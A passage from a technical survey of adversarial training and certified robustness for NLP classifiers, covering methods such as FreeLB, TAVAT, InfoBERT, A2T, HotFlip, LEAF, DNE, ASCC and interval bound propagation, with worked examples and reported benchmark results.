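*FreeLB* raises another objection, known as the stale-gradient problem. FreeAT updates the parameters and the perturbation at the same time, so it computes each from the old value of the other. In the running example, the first update moves the weights from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.869, 0.934)$, but the perturbation $(-0.15, -0.2)$ still points against the old weights. Under the new weights, it gives a loss of 0.3082, compared with 0.3087 for the worst perturbation of the same length.

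The difference is tiny here even with a learning rate of 1. Fine-tuning uses far lower rates ($5\times10^{-6}$ for one of the tasks in *FreeLB*), so the parameters barely move between steps. Staleness therefore probably doesn't explain FreeAT's weaker results on language tasks, though *FreeLB* doesn't measure its effect separately.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, save computation differently. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. If $h$ is that layer's output, the chain rule gives

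$$\nabla_r\,\ell = J^\top p, \qquad p = \nabla_h\,\ell,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to the input. Computing $p$ takes a full pass, but $J$ involves only one layer. Their algorithm, YOPO, computes $p$, holds it constant for $n$ cheap updates of the perturbation, and repeats this $m$ times. YOPO-5-2 thus makes ten updates with five full passes, whereas ten-step PGD needs ten. It adds up the parameter gradients from the $m$ rounds and updates the parameters once at the end, which avoids stale parameters. Taken literally, the published formula includes the gradient at the final perturbation, which would require one more full pass than the paper counts.

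Zhang and colleagues report training four to five times faster than PGD on images, with comparable robustness. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) proves convergence by treating the gradients computed with the constant $p$ as approximate. But if the first layer is linear, $J$ is constant too, so all $n$ updates go in the same direction and amount to one step $n$ times as long, as *FreeLB* points out. To test YOPO fairly on RoBERTa, the *FreeLB* team therefore treated everything up to the end of the first transformer block as the first layer. FreeLB still scored about one point higher on three small tasks, but scores varied by a similar amount between runs.

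### FreeLB, line by line

In *FreeLB*, Zhu and colleagues keep PGD's several steps and use the parameter gradient from each one. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a random perturbation $r_0$, with each coordinate uniform between $-\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ and $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Set the accumulated parameter gradient $G$ to zero.
2. Run the classifier on $s + r_0$ and backpropagate the loss to both the parameters and the embeddings.
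3. Add $1/K$ times the parameter gradient to $G$.
4. Use the embedding gradient to take one PGD step from $r_0$ to $r_1$, including the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from $r_1$, then from $r_2$, until there have been $K$ passes.
6. Update the parameters once, using $G$.

The parameters stay fixed throughout the search, so no gradient is stale. The update uses the average gradient at $K$ perturbed copies of each text, as if the batch were $K$ times larger, which explains the "LB" (large batch) in the name. The algorithm approximately minimises

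$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{r\in I_{n,t}}\; -\log p(y_n\mid s_n+r;\theta),$$

where $I_{n,t}$ contains the perturbations of text $n$ that are within $\eta t$ of its random start and no longer than $\epsilon$. For $t = 0$ this set contains only the random start, so there is nothing to maximise.

The sum stops at $K-1$, so FreeLB never trains on its last perturbation. Step 4 of the final round computes $r_K$, and the algorithm then discards it. With a zero start, two steps of 0.25 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the running example gives

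| | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| Losses used for training | 0.474 | 0.313 and 0.387 |
| Value of the objective | 0.474 | 0.350 |
| Parameter gradient | (−0.264, −0.038) | (−0.271, −0.115) |
| Full passes | 3 | 2 |

FreeLB could use a third pass to include the loss of 0.474, which would raise its average to 0.391 with the same amount of computation as PGD.

FreeLB is therefore a milder objective than PGD with the same settings. To first order, the zero-start version adds $\tfrac12\eta(K-1)\|g\|$ to the clean loss, or $0.125\|g\|$ in the example, while PGD adds $0.5\|g\|$. *FreeLB* compares the two methods with the same step size and number of steps, so some of FreeLB's advantage on GLUE could come from the weaker penalty rather than the averaging.

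The settings Zhu and colleagues published are milder still, with $K = 2$ for the four largest GLUE tasks and $K = 3$ for most of the others. With $K = 2$, half of the training copies are perturbed only by random noise, with a typical length of about $0.58\epsilon$, and the other half add a single ascent step to that noise.

The argument for averaging is that a classifier should generalise better if it is stable under several perturbations of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that stability under $T$ transformations can reduce generalisation error by a factor of up to $\sqrt{T}$. The benefit could be much smaller with two or three similar perturbations.

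FreeLB also omits Miyato and colleagues' normalisation of embeddings, so training could reduce the penalty by enlarging the embeddings. They can't grow much during brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but the omission would matter more in training from scratch.

### Keeping the same dropout mask

A dropout mask is the random selection set to zero on a given pass, and each mask effectively defines a different network. If FreeLB drew a new mask at every ascent step, it would compute a perturbation that raises the loss of one network and then train another network on it. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one mask per batch and keep it for all $K$ passes. The objective becomes an average over masks, with a separate inner search for each.

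Keeping the mask raised the median score over five runs by 1.0 point on RTE, 0.5 on MRPC and 1.8 on CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The standard deviations between runs were 0.7 to 1.3 points, so only the CoLA gain is clearly larger than this variation.

### How much the loss rises nearby

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much a perturbation could raise the loss on development-set texts, which the models had not trained on. They used a 2,000-step PGD search and included only texts that all three models classified correctly. The table gives medians in units of 0.0001.

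| Task | Rise, ordinary training | Rise, PGD | Rise, FreeLB | Clean loss, ordinary training | Clean loss, PGD | Clean loss, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 5.1 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| CoLA | 6.1 | 128.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 436.1 | 7.2 |
| MRPC | 102 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 54 | 27 |

FreeLB had the smallest rise on every task. Zhu and colleagues set the search radius separately for each text, reducing it until the FreeLB model classified everything inside it correctly. This favours FreeLB, but the medians hardly changed when they used the PGD model to set the radius instead.

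The figures are limited evidence of robustness. The largest median rise in loss is only 0.013, and a prediction with two labels changes when the loss reaches 0.693, so the typical text was far from being misclassified under any of the three methods. The standard deviations are much larger than the medians (about 1.5 for ordinary training on RTE), so a minority of texts had much larger rises that are not reflected in the medians. On CoLA, the PGD model's clean loss was 60 times that of the FreeLB model, so its large rise may mostly reflect lower confidence.

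Zhu and colleagues say that the results agree with the models' accuracy. This holds for RTE and CoLA, but on MRPC the FreeLB model scored lower than the ordinary one (91.17 versus 91.67), even though FreeLB's loss rose less.

### TAVAT: perturbations that belong to words

*TAVAT* builds on FreeLB and keeps its average of negative log-likelihoods, but changes which perturbations the search can use. It trains on $s + r + u$, where $r$ is FreeLB's perturbation of the whole text and $u$ is a second perturbation with a separate part $u_i$ for each word.

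The first is its starting point. TAVAT stores a perturbation for every word in the vocabulary, starts $u_i$ from the stored vector and saves the result after the last step. FreeAT also carries perturbations from batch to batch, but by position instead of by word.

TAVAT also limits each word separately. It updates $u_i$ by

$$u_i \leftarrow n_i\left(u_i + \eta\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}\right), \qquad n_i = \frac{\|u_i\|}{\max_j\|u_j\|},$$

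and then projects the whole of $u$ onto the ball of radius $\epsilon$. The stated aim is to allow larger perturbations for words with larger gradients. As printed, however, the formula divides each word's gradient by its own length, and $n_i$ depends only on the existing perturbation. The size of the gradient never enters. Words get larger perturbations if their stored vectors are already long or if their gradients keep pointing the same way.

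In an ablation with BERT on RTE, accuracy was 70.0% with neither change, 72.5% with stored perturbations alone, 73.0% with word-level limits alone and 74.0% with both. Part of TAVAT's gain over FreeLB could come from a larger total perturbation. The experiments used FreeLB's values of $\epsilon$, but TAVAT limits $r$ and $u$ to $\epsilon$ separately, so their sum can be up to $2\epsilon$ long.

*TAVAT* claims no overhead compared with earlier methods. It does use the same number of full passes as FreeLB, but it stores perturbations in a second table as large as the embedding table.

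### InfoBERT: penalties on information

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, add two penalties based on mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Replacing the label term with its usual bound turns their objective into the minimisation of

$$-\log p(y\mid s;\theta) + n\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;T_i) - \gamma\sum_{j=1}^{M} I(T_{k_j};Z).$$

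Here $X_i$ is the word at position $i$ of a text of $n$ words, $T_i$ is its embedding, $Z$ is the model's summary of the whole text, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. In adversarial training, the first term uses perturbed embeddings.

The middle term penalises embeddings for carrying more information about the words than the task needs. The last term ties the summary to $M$ selected words. To choose them, InfoBERT computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding and ranks the words by the length of that gradient. It leaves out the words with the largest gradients, which are easy to attack, and those with the smallest, which are often punctuation or words like "the". For example, it might keep the words ranked between 50% and 80%.

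Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between performance on clean and adversarial text has an upper bound that falls as $I(X_i;T_i)$ falls. The bound also contains a constant that doesn't shrink, so it can't guarantee a small gap. If every word has its own vector, the embedding identifies the word exactly, so the true mutual information is the same whatever the vectors are. The middle term, which penalizes this mutual information, can then affect training only through the approximation that replaces the true value.

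### Measured training times

In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) timed several methods while training BERT for seven passes over MR, a set of film-review snippets. Their table gives GPU time without a unit, so only the ratios are meaningful. DSRM perturbs embeddings with one gradient step, and FreeLB++ is a version of FreeLB with a larger $\epsilon$.

| Training | Gradient steps on the perturbation | GPU time | Relative to ordinary training |
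|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 365 | 1.0 |
| DSRM | 1 | 883 | 2.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 30 | 4,648 | 12.7 |
| InfoBERT | 15 | 5,404 | 14.8 |

DSRM's training time is close to that of the two passes that one-step training should need. FreeLB++ increased training time by much less than the 30-fold that its number of steps implies, perhaps because some of the work in an ordinary run isn't repeated with every step. InfoBERT took more than twice as long per step as FreeLB++, probably partly because it estimates mutual information.

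These times depend on the number of steps as much as on the method. FreeLB with its original two or three steps should take two to three times as long as ordinary training, judging by the number of passes. It is "free" only compared with PGD, and Zhu and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as significant.

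## Training on altered text and on sets of synonyms

Embedding perturbations are convenient because gradients lead straight to them, but an attacker can only submit text. Training can instead use altered texts that an attacker could submit. The objective keeps its form, and a set of permitted texts replaces the ball:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{x'\in B(x_n)} -\log p(y_n\mid x';\theta).$$

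Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th training text, and $B(x_n)$ is the set containing that text and every permitted alteration of it. For word substitution, each word has a list of synonyms, and $B(x_n)$ contains every text made by replacing any number of words in $x_n$ with synonyms from their lists.

Such sets are finite but too large to evaluate in full. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allows up to eight substitutes per word, which gives the median IMDB review $10^{31}$ permitted versions. Every method in this area therefore either searches a small part of the set or replaces it with a larger set that is easier to handle.

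### Fixed and regenerated examples

Data augmentation, the method that needs the least computation, makes altered texts once, before training, and adds them to the training set with the labels of the original texts. If the alterations are random, the added loss approximates the average loss over $B(x_n)$ rather than the maximum.

Suppose the word in the running example has two synonyms, at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.1, 0.1)$. The losses are 0.313 for the original word, 0.324 for the first synonym and 0.390 for the second. The average is 0.343 and the maximum is 0.390. A random draw picks the worst choice a third of the time for one word, but it picks the worst combination for 20 such words only about once in 3.5 billion draws.

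Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered versions of each IMDB review to the training set of a convolutional network (CNN), which computes features from short runs of neighbouring words. They then attacked the network with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates altered texts. Training on the added versions raised accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 35.2%, but even using up to 64 versions per review didn't make the network highly robust.

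*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) draws new random synonyms in every epoch (a full pass through the training data). This trains the classifier on more combinations of synonyms without a larger training set, but the synonyms are still chosen without regard to which words make the classifier more likely to err.

A fixed set of adversarial texts has a different weakness, which is that the texts are adversarial only for the classifier used to generate them. In the running example, $(1.1, 0.1)$ is the worse synonym at first. Four gradient steps of size 1 on that synonym alone take the weights from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(1.61, 0.89)$. The loss is then 0.145 at $(1.1, 0.1)$ and 0.150 at $(0.8, 0.6)$, so $(0.8, 0.6)$ is now the worse synonym. Adversarial training therefore regenerates its examples against the current parameters, and the difficulty is doing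 this fast enough.

### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of every possible swap from a single gradient. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ moves the embedding by $v_b - v_a$, so to first order the loss changes by

$$\ell(x_{a\to b}) - \ell(x) \approx (v_b - v_a)\cdot\nabla_s\,\ell.$$

The paper writes this as the difference between two entries of the gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the current symbol's position and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying that vector by the embedding table gives the embedding, so the two forms are equal. The formula uses the whole distance to the new word, whereas iAdvT-Text rescales each direction to length 1.

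In the running example the gradient is $(-0.161, -0.215)$.

| Synonym | Change in embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.4) | 0.070 | 0.077 |

The estimate ranks the synonyms correctly but is slightly too low for the larger move, because the loss curves upward. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all swaps at all positions, while computing the true values would require a forward pass for each swap.

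The approximation is less accurate for several swaps at once because it adds up their separate effects. In the two-word network of the previous section, with score $1 - 0.4a - 4ab$, suppose that one synonym moves the first word by 0.4 and another moves the second word by 0.3. The estimated increases in loss are 0.043 and zero, but making both swaps raises the loss by 0.216, from 0.313 to 0.529. HotFlip's attack handles this with beam search, which keeps the ten best partial sequences of edits and computes a new gradient after each edit.

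Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier that reads AG News character by character. They found beam search too slow for training, so they flipped 20% of the characters in each training text at once, using the estimates from one backward pass. The test attack used beam search to change up to 10% of the characters.

| Training | Error on unaltered text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
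| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Embedding perturbations, after Miyato and colleagues | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

In this experiment, training on real edits to the text gave more protection than training on perturbed embeddings, and most of the benefit came from choosing the edits by gradient. The attack still succeeded on over two thirds of the texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the test attack being stronger than the one used in training.

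The edits rarely misled people, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on unaltered texts and 85.71% on altered ones. Swapping whole words is more likely to change the meaning, so each replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and an embedding with a cosine similarity to the original's above 0.8. Under these constraints, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

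### A2T: regenerating examples once per epoch

In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) applied the objective to BERT and RoBERTa with $\lambda = 1$. They called their method A2T, for "attacking to training".

1. Train for one epoch on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack its texts in turn, until the successful adversarial examples number 20% of the training set. Skip texts on which the attack fails.
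3. Train for one epoch on the original and adversarial texts together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, attacking the current model each time.

The adversarial examples can be up to one epoch out of date. Generating them for each batch would keep them current, but the attack needs its own neural network, which takes up GPU memory that training also needs.

A2T also reduces the computation needed for the attack. TextFooler ranks words for replacement by deleting each one and rerunning the classifier, which can take hundreds of passes for a long text. A2T ranks them by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their embeddings, which takes only one forward and one backward pass. Unlike HotFlip's formula, this ranking doesn't predict which replacement will work, so A2T still has to try the candidates.

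The candidate replacements come from a stored list of each word's nearest neighbours in "counter-fitted" embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A DistilBERT model, which needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder, then checks that the altered text is similar in meaning to the original.

Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 with TextFooler using the gradient ranking, and 5,988 with A2T. Even at A2T's speed, generating the 4,000 examples it requires for each epoch on IMDB would take at least 6.7 hours without parallel processing.

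The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training. The BAE attack finds replacement words with a masked language model, while PWWS takes them from WordNet and PSO from HowNet, both hand-built dictionaries. Yelp contains business reviews, and in SNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
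| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Yoo and Qi conclude that training with A2T also defends a classifier against attacks not used in training. Their results support this for IMDB and for PSO on Yelp, but most of the other improvements are only a few points, so the classifier learned mainly to resist the attack used in training.

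Another of their tests shows why robustness should also be measured on adversarial examples generated against the model being tested. The A2T-trained model correctly classified 93.96% of a set of IMDB reviews on which TextFooler had fooled ordinary BERT. When TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, 66.0% of its attempts succeeded.

Yoo and Qi also compared A2T with two ordinary augmentation methods that added about as many texts. One translated texts into German and back, and the other, SSMBA, generated variations without attacking the classifier. On IMDB, the A2T attack's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1% with translation, 29.5% with SSMBA, and 12.7% with A2T training. So part of the gain on long reviews comes from more varied text, but most of it comes from choosing texts that the classifier gets wrong.

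Clean accuracy barely changed. For BERT it rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and fell from 90.29% to 90.16% on SNLI. A variant that took its replacements from a masked language model lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets for both BERT and RoBERTa. Such a model predicts words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning, so some of the labels copied from the original texts were probably wrong.

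### LEAF: a constant number of trials

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, reduced the search further with a method called LEAF. They applied it to the text encoder of CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. For one edit, the attack works in two rounds.

1. Choose 50 random positions in the text, put a space at each one in turn, and keep the position with the highest loss.
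2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the one with the highest loss.

The search takes 100 trials regardless of the text's length, so a GPU can process a whole batch in two rounds. Charmer, the attack it replaces, needs more trials for longer texts, which makes batching difficult.

LEAF's loss is the squared distance between the embedding of the altered text and the original CLIP model's embedding of the unaltered text, not a negative log-likelihood. Like the KL penalty of virtual adversarial training, it needs no labels, but its target comes from the original model and stays fixed. The search for altered text only compares losses, so it would work equally well with a negative log-likelihood.

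The table shows results after one epoch of training with each attack. CLIP classifies AG News articles without task-specific training, and the test uses the stronger Charmer attack with one character changed.

| Attack used in training | Seconds per batch of 128 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, thorough | 118.19 | 76.70% | 60.17% |
| Charmer, fast | 15.17 | 76.37% | 60.20% |
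| LEAF, 50 trials per round | 3.23 | 76.63% | 59.80% |
| LEAF, 20 trials per round | 1.83 | 76.87% | 58.30% |

LEAF with 50 trials was 37 times faster than thorough Charmer and lost less than half a point of robustness. In a larger CLIP model trained for 30 epochs, accuracy under attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%.

Random edits provided about half of LEAF's benefit. With one trial per round, LEAF makes a random edit, and this gained 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 for fifty trials. Random changes provided a much smaller share of the benefit in the HotFlip experiment. The test attack here could change only one character, while HotFlip could change a tenth of the text.

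LEAF also forbids edits that create a new English word. Without this rule, the text encoder is trained to treat two different words as if they meant the same. This hurt image classification, which uses the same encoder. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 74.7% before text training to 65.5% after training without the rule.

### Mixing synonyms: DNE and ASCC

Gradient search is easier in a continuous set than among separate words. The smallest convex set that contains a word and its synonyms is their convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of their embeddings:

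$$\hat v = \sum_j \beta_j v_j, \qquad \beta_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\beta_j = 1.$$

In the running example, the hull is the triangle with corners at $(1.0, 0.5)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1.1, 0.1)$. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give the point $(0.99, 0.40)$, with a score of 0.914 and a loss of 0.337.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) draws the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose samples are non-negative numbers that add up to one. A parameter controls whether the draws fall near single words or near the average of all the words. The method, DNE, then changes the weights in several gradient steps that raise the loss, and trains with the negative log-likelihood on every point along the way, much as FreeLB does. At test time it samples 16 mixtures of the submitted text and averages the predictions, giving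 more weight to confident ones.

If an attacker has already replaced a word, DNE averages over samples around the replacement, some of which lie outside the original word's hull. During training, DNE therefore extends the hull to synonyms of synonyms, giving them less than half the weight of direct synonyms.

In an ablation on IMDB, the full method had 75.4% accuracy under the genetic attack. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the extended hull, 40.8% without the gradient search and 66.0% without the averaging. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points.

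DNE also updates the embedding of every word in a mixture. With the weights above, the two synonyms receive 20% and 30% of the gradient, so words with similar meanings move together during training. When Zhou and colleagues updated only the original word's embedding, accuracy under attack fell to 62.6%.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, search the same kind of hull without sampling. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), writes the weights as a softmax of unrestricted numbers, so gradient steps can never leave the hull and no projection is needed. The objective for one text of $n$ words is

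$$-\log p(y\mid s) + \max_{\beta}\Big[\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big] - \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\beta_i)\Big], \qquad H(\beta_i) = -\sum_j \beta_{ij}\log\beta_{ij},$$

where $\hat s$ contains the mixed embeddings. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the KL term penalises a changed prediction, as in TRADES.

The last term encourages sparsity. The entropy $H$ is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when the weights are equal, so subtracting it pushes the search towards real words. For the one-word text, the entropy is 1.099 when the weights are equal and 0.693 when two words have half the weight each. The entropy doesn't depend on the classifier's parameters, so it affects which perturbation the search finds but adds no gradient to the parameter update.

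A linear classifier with two labels doesn't need the term, because its loss over a triangle is always highest at a corner. But a deep network's loss can be highest at a point between words, which an attacker can't use. In one of Dong and colleagues' ablations, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 increased accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and under the genetic attack from 75.1% to 78.2%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 80.6% to 82.2%, which suggests that the unreal mixtures were making training harder for no benefit.

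Their comparison of perturbation sets used an LSTM on IMDB. The figures are accuracies under attack.

| Training set of perturbations | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball, after Miyato and colleagues | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box around the synonyms, after Jia and colleagues | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Swaps chosen by HotFlip's estimate | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Convex hull, ASCC | 79.0% | 77.1% |

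The methods differ in their losses as well as their sets, so the table can't isolate the effect of the hull's shape. Still, the gap between the ball and the methods below it is large enough to show that information about synonyms helps against attacks that use synonyms. The resulting embeddings were also useful by themselves, since an LSTM initialized with them and trained normally kept 73.4% accuracy under attack.

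### Interval bound propagation through one layer

Jia and colleagues replaced searching with interval bound propagation (IBP), which earlier researchers had developed for images. IBP computes an upper bound on the loss for any permitted substitution. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) independently took the same approach in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

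Jia and colleagues' version first encloses the synonyms' embeddings in a box, where each coordinate ranges from its smallest to its largest value among the permitted words. For the three words of the example, the first coordinate lies in $[0.8, 1.1]$ and the second in $[0.1, 0.6]$.

A linear layer then turns these intervals into an interval for the score. If $l$ and $u$ are the vectors of lower and upper ends, the score lies within $c \pm h$, where

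$$c = w\cdot\frac{l+u}{2} + b, \qquad h = |w|\cdot\frac{u-l}{2},$$

$b$ is the bias and $|w|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, $c = 0.85$ and $h = 0.29$, so the score is between 0.56 and 1.14. The loss falls as the score rises, so it is largest at 0.56, where it equals 0.452.

The true worst case is lower, at 0.390, because no word lies at the corner $(0.8, 0.1)$ that gives the low score. The table compares the sets that different methods use.

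| Set that contains the three words | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| The words themselves | 0.390 |
| Convex hull | 0.390 |
| Smallest ball around the original word (radius 0.412) | 0.442 |
| Box | 0.452 |

Deeper networks repeat the calculation layer by layer. An activation function that never decreases maps the ends of an interval to the ends of a new one. When two intervals are multiplied, as in an LSTM's gates, the ends of the new interval are the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. Jia and colleagues also derived a rule for the softmax function, which attention layers use.

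The intervals become looser with depth because IBP treats the activations of a layer as independent. Suppose one layer copies the first coordinate twice and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but IBP subtracts $[0.8, 1.1]$ from itself and gets $[-0.3, 0.3]$.

Huang and colleagues tighten the first step. They limit the number of substitutions and pass each text with one substitution through the first layer before forming intervals. For the one-word example, this gives exactly 0.390. When they allow $\delta$ substitutions, they move each of these texts $\delta$ times as far from the original, which covers all the combinations but loosens the bound.

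### The training loss

If $\bar\ell$ is the upper bound on the loss, Jia and colleagues minimise the sum over the training texts of

$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell(x;\theta) + \kappa\,\bar\ell(x;\theta).$$

With $\kappa = 0.5$, the example gives 0.383. This loss is the averaged objective from the section on the worst-case term, with an upper bound in place of the adversarial loss. The bound is differentiable, so no inner search is necessary. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the same as if the text's word were at $(0.8, 0.1)$. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of loss, but they apply $\kappa$ to the ordinary term and reduce $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.25 during training.

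Bounds on a network that has had only ordinary training are usually too loose to be useful, so the network must be trained to tighten them. Jia and colleagues add a trainable layer that transforms each word's embedding before forming the box, so that training can rearrange synonyms to fit a smaller box. Without this layer, no CNN had a certified accuracy above 52.2% on the development set. They also start each box as a single point and enlarge it gradually. Starting with full-sized boxes lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

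An epoch of IBP training took two to four times as long as an ordinary epoch. Formento and colleagues measured larger slowdowns for FreeLB++ and InfoBERT, but they were training BERT, and the networks trained with IBP were much smaller.

### Lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss

Any permitted text that a search finds has a loss no greater than the worst case, and the IBP bound can't be below it:

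$$\ell(x'_{\text{found}};\theta) \;\le\; \max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(x';\theta) \;\le\; \bar\ell(x;\theta).$$

Search therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and interval propagation gives an upper bound. In the example, a random search that tried only the first synonym would find a loss of 0.324, the true worst-case loss is 0.390, and interval propagation gives 0.452. All three are below 0.693, but only the upper bound proves by itself that no permitted substitution changes the prediction.

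A search of the convex hull doesn't give an upper bound on the highest loss from word substitutions, because it may miss the point in the hull where the loss is highest. Its result may not be a lower bound either, because the search may find a mixture with a higher loss than any real word.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted substitution. Certified accuracy, the share for which interval bound propagation (IBP) can prove this, is a lower bound. Jia and colleagues report both for their CNN on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

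| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The IBP-trained network's true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, while the augmented network's could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Certification took 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, compared with over three hours for the attack.

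Huang and colleagues measured the gap directly by trying every combination of up to three edits on SST and two on AG News, as many as 1.4 million combinations per text. They used HotFlip for the adversarial training.

| Data and edits | Training | Clean accuracy | Under HotFlip | Under all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, characters | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
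| SST, synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, synonyms | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, characters | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG News, characters | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The first row is the best reason to distrust accuracy under a single attack. The classifier seemed robust to typing errors, but some other combination of errors changed its prediction on about two thirds of the texts where HotFlip had failed. With synonyms, the largest set had only 5,136 versions, and HotFlip missed little. In that setting, IBP's worst-case accuracy was 1.9 points higher than adversarial training's, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower, a loss that outweighs the gain for most uses.

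Accuracy on clean text can fall further. Jia and colleagues' CNN fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB, and their simplest SNLI model fell from 83% to 79%. The IBP-trained CNN reached only 86% on its own training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. The training objective limited its accuracy, either because the bounds were loose or because they were hard to optimise.

### A guarantee for a known list of synonyms

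Every certificate covers only a list of permitted edits. Jia and colleagues' guarantee covers replacing any number of words with substitutes from their list, but not inserting or deleting a word, paraphrasing the sentence, or using a synonym that the list leaves out. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 24,389 have no substitute, so the certificate holds only if the attacker doesn't change those words. DNE and ASCC depend on their lists in the same way during training.

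A longer list of synonyms covers more substitutions but can also include words that change the meaning of the text. Jia and colleagues considered giving one shared embedding to all words connected by a chain of synonyms, so that swapping them could not change a classifier's output. One chain would have joined 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". DNE uses synonyms of synonyms, which are only two links along such a chain, but each link increases the risk that the copied label is wrong.

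### From small networks to transformers

The certified networks in both 2019 papers were small. Huang and colleagues used shallow CNNs and warned that the bounds would probably become looser with more layers. Jia and colleagues certified an LSTM at 63.0% on IMDB, compared with 74.2% for the CNN, and attributed the gap to the LSTM's long chains of computation.

Zhou and colleagues credit Shi and others with developing the first method for verifying transformers in 2020, but verifying a trained network is easier than training one to have tight bounds. In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues left the entry for BERT with IBP blank because it was unclear whether IBP could be applied. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried it and got no usable result because the bound grew exponentially with depth.

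One way around this is to certify a classifier from its outputs alone, so that the network's depth doesn't matter. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) describes SAFER as a method of this kind. SAFER makes many copies of a text with random synonym substitutions and derives its certificate from the statistics of the predicted labels. Goyal and colleagues add that such methods suit models that read characters or word pieces, which they say IBP cannot handle. Huang and colleagues' character-level results contradict that claim about IBP for characters, but word pieces are difficult for IBP because a synonym may split into a different number of pieces.

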